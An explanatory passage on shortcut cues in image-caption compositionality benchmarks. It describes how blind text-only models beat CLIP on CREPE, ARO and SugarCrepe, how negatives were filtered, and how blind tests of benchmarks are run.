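Removing easy examples from a dataset can introduce new cues. Gururangan and colleagues considered deleting every contradiction that contains the word "no", since a model can guess the label from that word. The remaining sentences with "no" would then mostly be entailed or neutral, and a model could learn that "no" rules out a contradiction. They suggest balancing such words across the labels instead.

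## Image captions whose hard negatives gave themselves away

Researchers usually add hard negatives to make a shortcut useless, but in tests that ask a program to match an image with its caption, the hard negatives created a new one. Many of these wrong captions were worded so oddly that a program could reject them without seeing the image. On most of these tests, a program that never saw the images beat the image models.

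### Testing how objects and attributes combine

CLIP, released by OpenAI in 2021, turns an image and a caption into vectors and scores the match by their cosine similarity. It recognises objects well but often misses how they relate. Given a photo of a horse eating grass, it may score "the grass is eating the horse" as highly as "the horse is eating the grass".

Benchmarks for this weakness give a model an image, its true caption and one or more false captions that differ from the true one by a small edit. For example, the true caption may be "a girl in white facing a man in black" and the false one "a girl in black facing a man in white". Both mention the same people and colours, so the model has to match each colour to the right person. The model is correct if it scores the true caption highest, as in Hit@1, but it chooses among only two to six captions.

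People usually wrote the true captions, while programs made the false ones by replacing a word, swapping two words, shuffling the sentence, or inserting "no" or "not".

### Choosing a caption without the image

In *SUGARCREPE*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested two blind models, which receive the captions but not the image, on three of these benchmarks. One, Vera, estimates how plausible a statement is, and the other judges grammar. Each picks the caption it scores highest. The table compares their accuracy on six of the ten tasks with that of the best of 17 CLIP models.

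| Benchmark and edit | Guessing | Vera | Grammar model | Best CLIP model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREPE, words swapped | 16.7% | 70.8% | 50.9% | 32.7% |
| CREPE, negation inserted | 16.7% | 66.2% | 9.8% | 31.3% |
| ARO, attributes swapped | 50% | 82.6% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| ARO, COCO captions shuffled | 20% | 59.8% | 74.3% | 44.9% |
| VL-CheckList, relation replaced | 50% | 85.7% | 68.5% | 77.0% |
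| VL-CheckList, object replaced | 50% | 82.5% | 58.0% | 87.9% |

A blind model came first on nine of the ten tasks, all except the one in the last row. Hsieh and colleagues trace this to two biases in the false captions. Many are implausible, such as "olives and grape inside a plate", and many are not fluent, such as "books the looking at people are".

Shuffled captions are even easier for general language models to reject. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, found that such models picked the original out of five captions 95–99% of the time, compared with 46–60% for CLIP. Vo, Shoer and Penamakuri (2026), in *Whispers from the Neighbors*, got 97–98% with GPT-2, a 2019 language model.

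CLIP's low scores on these tests are still informative, because a model that does so badly is evidently not using the clues in the wording. High scores are harder to interpret, because a model could reach them by learning to recognize altered captions from their wording.

### Rewriting and filtering the false captions

Hsieh and colleagues built a replacement, SugarCrepe, with 7,512 items. Each has a photo from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with captions by people, and one false caption. They had ChatGPT write the false captions and told it to keep them grammatical and sensible. ChatGPT replaced an object, attribute or relation, swapped two objects or attributes, or added an object or attribute. The researchers then checked the new captions against the photos, since an edit can leave a caption true, as when "child" becomes "girl" and the child in the photo is a girl.

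ChatGPT's captions could still be slightly less plausible on average, so Hsieh and colleagues also filtered the items. For each item, they subtracted the false caption's score from the true caption's score, once with Vera and once with the grammar model. They placed the items in a 100-by-100 grid according to these two differences and compared each cell with its mirror image, where both differences have the opposite sign. If the two cells held different numbers of items, they dropped items at random from the fuller one until the numbers were equal.

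After filtering, each item whose true caption looks better is balanced by one whose false caption looks better by about the same amount. Vera's accuracy fell to about 49% and the grammar model's to 50%, while people scored 97–100%.

### Re-evaluating models trained on hard negatives

NegCLIP is a version of CLIP trained with altered captions as extra wrong answers. Hsieh and colleagues rebuilt the older tests from COCO captions, with two choices per image, to measure how much this training helps. The table compares ordinary CLIP, fine-tuned on COCO, with NegCLIP models each trained on one kind of edit.

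| Edit in training | Older-style test, CLIP | Older-style test, NegCLIP | SugarCrepe, CLIP | SugarCrepe, NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 77.1% | 94.5% | 84.8% | 88.3% |
| Swap | 68.8% | 94.5% | 70.8% | 76.2% |
| Negation | 61.2% | 99.5% | 85.6% | 85.8% |

(Each row shows the test with the same kind of edit. SugarCrepe has no negations, so the last row uses its additions.)

NegCLIP's gains shrink from 17 to 38 points on the older-style tests to between 0.3 and 5.4 points on SugarCrepe. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that NegCLIP had learned to recognise artificial captions rather than to understand how objects combine. Negation is the clearest case, because the word "no" or "not" is enough to identify the false caption. For the other edits, NegCLIP's training may explain part of the difference. It was trained on captions from the same program that made the older-style tests,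 so it may have learned a real skill that did not carry over to ChatGPT's edits.

### SugarCrepe has giveaways too

Two years later, *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar* (Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 benchmarks and found that blind models could do well on SugarCrepe after all. It used two kinds of blind model.

The first was LLaMA2-13B, a general language model that gives each word or piece of a word a probability based on the words before it. A caption's score was either the sum or the average of the logarithms of these probabilities. The sum falls with every extra word, so it favours short captions, while the average is meant to measure plausibility alone.

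The second was BlindCap, an image-captioning model that they trained on web data and tested without images. The version in the table had further training on COCO captions.

| Edit in SugarCrepe | CLIP | LLaMA2, sum | LLaMA2, average | BlindCap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object added | 77.2% | 92.0% | 16.3% | 97.8% |
| Attribute added | 68.2% | 93.6% | 51.6% | 99.3% |
| Objects swapped | 61.4% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 74.4% |
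| Attributes swapped | 64.0% | 69.5% | 71.5% | 78.4% |
| Relation replaced | 69.2% | 67.4% | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Attribute replaced | 80.0% | 59.0% | 55.3% | 74.0% |
| Object replaced | 90.9% | 46.3% | 43.2% | 71.6% |
| Average | 72.9% | 70.9% | 52.5% | 82.4% |

BlindCap beats CLIP by 9.5 points on average. This CLIP model is small, but none of the 17 that Hsieh and colleagues tested averages more than 81.9%. The best blind models also beat CLIP on the benchmarks VL-CheckList, by 7.6 points, and VALSE, by 1.4.

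The filter missed a length cue in the additions. In one of the examples that Hsieh and colleagues gave ChatGPT, "an elephant" under a tree becomes "an elephant and a squirrel". An addition makes the false caption longer, so a rule that picks the shorter caption should get nearly all of these items right. Additions make up 37% of SugarCrepe, so the rule would score about 68% overall even if it did no better than chance on the rest.

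The filter had balanced plausibility and grammar only as measured by two particular models. When Udandarao and colleagues replaced the grammar model with one from the same family that was trained on Quora question pairs, it chose correctly for 96.6% of the added objects, compared with 46.2% for the model used in the filter.

The style of COCO captions is another clue. Further training on them raised BlindCap's accuracy on replaced objects from 58.5% to 71.6%, probably because it learned which things COCO captions tend to mention. *Removing Distributional Discrepancies in Captions Improves Image-Text Alignment* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reported how such a clue arises: when GPT altered COCO captions, it often changed airplanes to boats and giraffes to elephants. Each sentence was fluent, but giraffes became more common in the true captions and elephants in the false ones.

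A text-only classifier that Li and colleagues trained on their captions sorted 75.9% of new ones correctly. The same procedure gave 69.0% on SugarCrepe.

Udandarao and colleagues found a similar problem in benchmarks where the model must pick the right image instead of the right caption. Some of these benchmarks use AI-generated negatives, which are easy to tell from real photographs.

### What balancing requires

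All these clues exist because different processes produced the positives and the negatives. The same thing happened in DW-HN29K, where different names marked the matches, and in early CORPFAM data, where missing addresses marked the parent companies. Removing one clue may leave others.

The exact requirement concerns pairs of captions. Let q(x, y) be the share of items in which caption x is true and caption y is false. A blind model sees both captions without knowing which is which, so the best it can do is choose the one that is more often true in that pairing. Its highest possible accuracy is

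Σ max(q(x, y), q(y, x)),

where the sum runs over all pairs, ignoring order. This equals 1/2 only if q(x, y) = q(y, x) for every pair. In SugarCrepe, a pair of captions normally occurs only once, so a model that had memorised the answers could score 100% without the images. For a model that has not, the question is whether clues from some pairs also work on others.

Winoground, a handmade benchmark of 400 items, meets the requirement exactly. Each item has two images and two captions that contain the same words in a different order, and each caption is true of only one image. A model gets a point only if it picks the right caption for both images. Lin and colleagues explain that a blind model picks the same caption both times, so it gets one image wrong and scores zero. However, the benchmark is small, and some items are hard for unrelated reasons, such as tiny or out-of-focus objects.

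A benchmark can't offset false captions made longer by added objects with false captions made shorter by deletions. Deleting the mention of a squirrel from a true caption leaves it true, because a caption doesn't have to mention everything in the picture. Adding a real object to the true caption and an invented one to the false caption would keep their lengths similar.

Udandarao and colleagues recommend taking positives and negatives from the same kind of source, either all real or all generated. They also suggest several true and false captions per image, and tests like Winoground that match images and captions in both directions. They advise against filtering with only one model.

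Filtering works better when the filter learns from the captions themselves. Li and colleagues removed the 30% of their data that a blind classifier had sorted correctly with the most confidence. A new classifier's accuracy was then 56.4%, down from 75.9%. Removing half the data lowered it to 51.3%, close to guessing, but left less to train on.

### When any edit looks like an error

Models trained on hard negatives can learn that every edited caption is false. In *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) tested this with edits that keep the meaning, such as changing "holding" to "grasping". A model had to score both the original and the reworded caption above a false one. This requirement lowered CLIP's accuracy by 12.9% and the accuracy of models trained on hard negatives by up to 38.7%. Part of the drop comes from the stricter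 rule, since a random guess succeeds one time in three instead of one in two.

The stricter rule can't explain why models change places. Peleg, Singh and Hein (2025), in *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning*, compared results on SugarCrepe and SugarCrepe++, which adds a second true caption in different words:

| Model | Replacements, SugarCrepe | Replacements, SugarCrepe++ | Swaps, SugarCrepe | Swaps, SugarCrepe++ |
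|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 80.0% | 69.5% | 62.7% | 45.7% |
| NegCLIP | 85.4% | 70.5% | 76.5% | 56.4% |
| DAC-LLM | 89.4% | 53.7% | 74.6% | 32.2% |

DAC-LLM, which was also trained on altered captions, scores well above CLIP on SugarCrepe but well below it on SugarCrepe++, where it does no better than guessing on swaps. NegCLIP outscores CLIP on both, so training on hard negatives doesn't always have this effect. Researchers still use the original SugarCrepe. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) reports results on it, in which DAC-LLM ranks first, but warns readers to interpret them carefully.

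### How to run a blind test

The general check for shortcuts is to remove the evidence the task is supposed to require and see whether a program can still tell positives from negatives. Hypothesis-only baselines do this by removing the premise, and the equivalent for captions is to remove the image.

As with those baselines, one score near or below chance does not show that a benchmark is free of shortcuts. Vo and colleagues found that GPT-2 scored 44.4% on SugarCrepe, and concluded that SugarCrepe, unlike ARO, can measure how well a model connects text to images. But they averaged the log-probabilities over the words, which hides the length clue. LLaMA2's averaged score is almost the same, 44.9%, when every item is weighted equally rather than every type of edit. That figure includes the items whose false caption adds an object, where LLaMA2 picks the false caption so often that reversing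 its choice would be right 84% of the time.

The choice between a sum and an average may also explain why two groups got opposite results from the language model Flan-T5-XL. It scored 40.9% on SugarCrepe's additions in tests by Lin and colleagues, but 97.2% on the added objects in tests by Udandarao and colleagues.

An untrained blind model can also miss patterns that a trained one would learn. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits a benchmark's questions into five parts and tests a text-only model on each part after training it on the other four. The paper compares MMStar, a set of questions about images, with the multiple-choice questions in VSI-Bench, which are about videos. Before training, the model gave the right answer an average probability of 24.2% on MMStar and 25.5% on VSI-Bench. After training, the figures were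 29.5% and 39.1%, so VSI-Bench had far more patterns to exploit. For example, the answer to more than half of its counting questions is 2.

A high blind score can come from what a model already knows rather than from how the benchmark was made. GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a test that requires specialised knowledge, without seeing the images. Training the text-only model on the other MMMU questions hardly helped it, so Brown and colleagues attribute most of GPT-4o's score to prior knowledge.

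A model that does well without images may still use them when it has them, as RoBERTa used the premises in SNLI. Lin and colleagues gave BLIP, a captioning model, random noise instead of photos, and it picked the right SugarCrepe caption 71–77% of the time, depending on the type of edit. With the real photos, it scored 91–93%. The difference measures the image's contribution better than either score alone.

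Brown and colleagues use the same difference to judge whether removing questions has improved a benchmark. They used hand-written filters aimed at predictable answers to remove 54% of VSI-Bench's questions. For a model trained on similar questions, the advantage of seeing the video grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. When they removed the same number of questions at random, the advantage stayed at 12.4 points.
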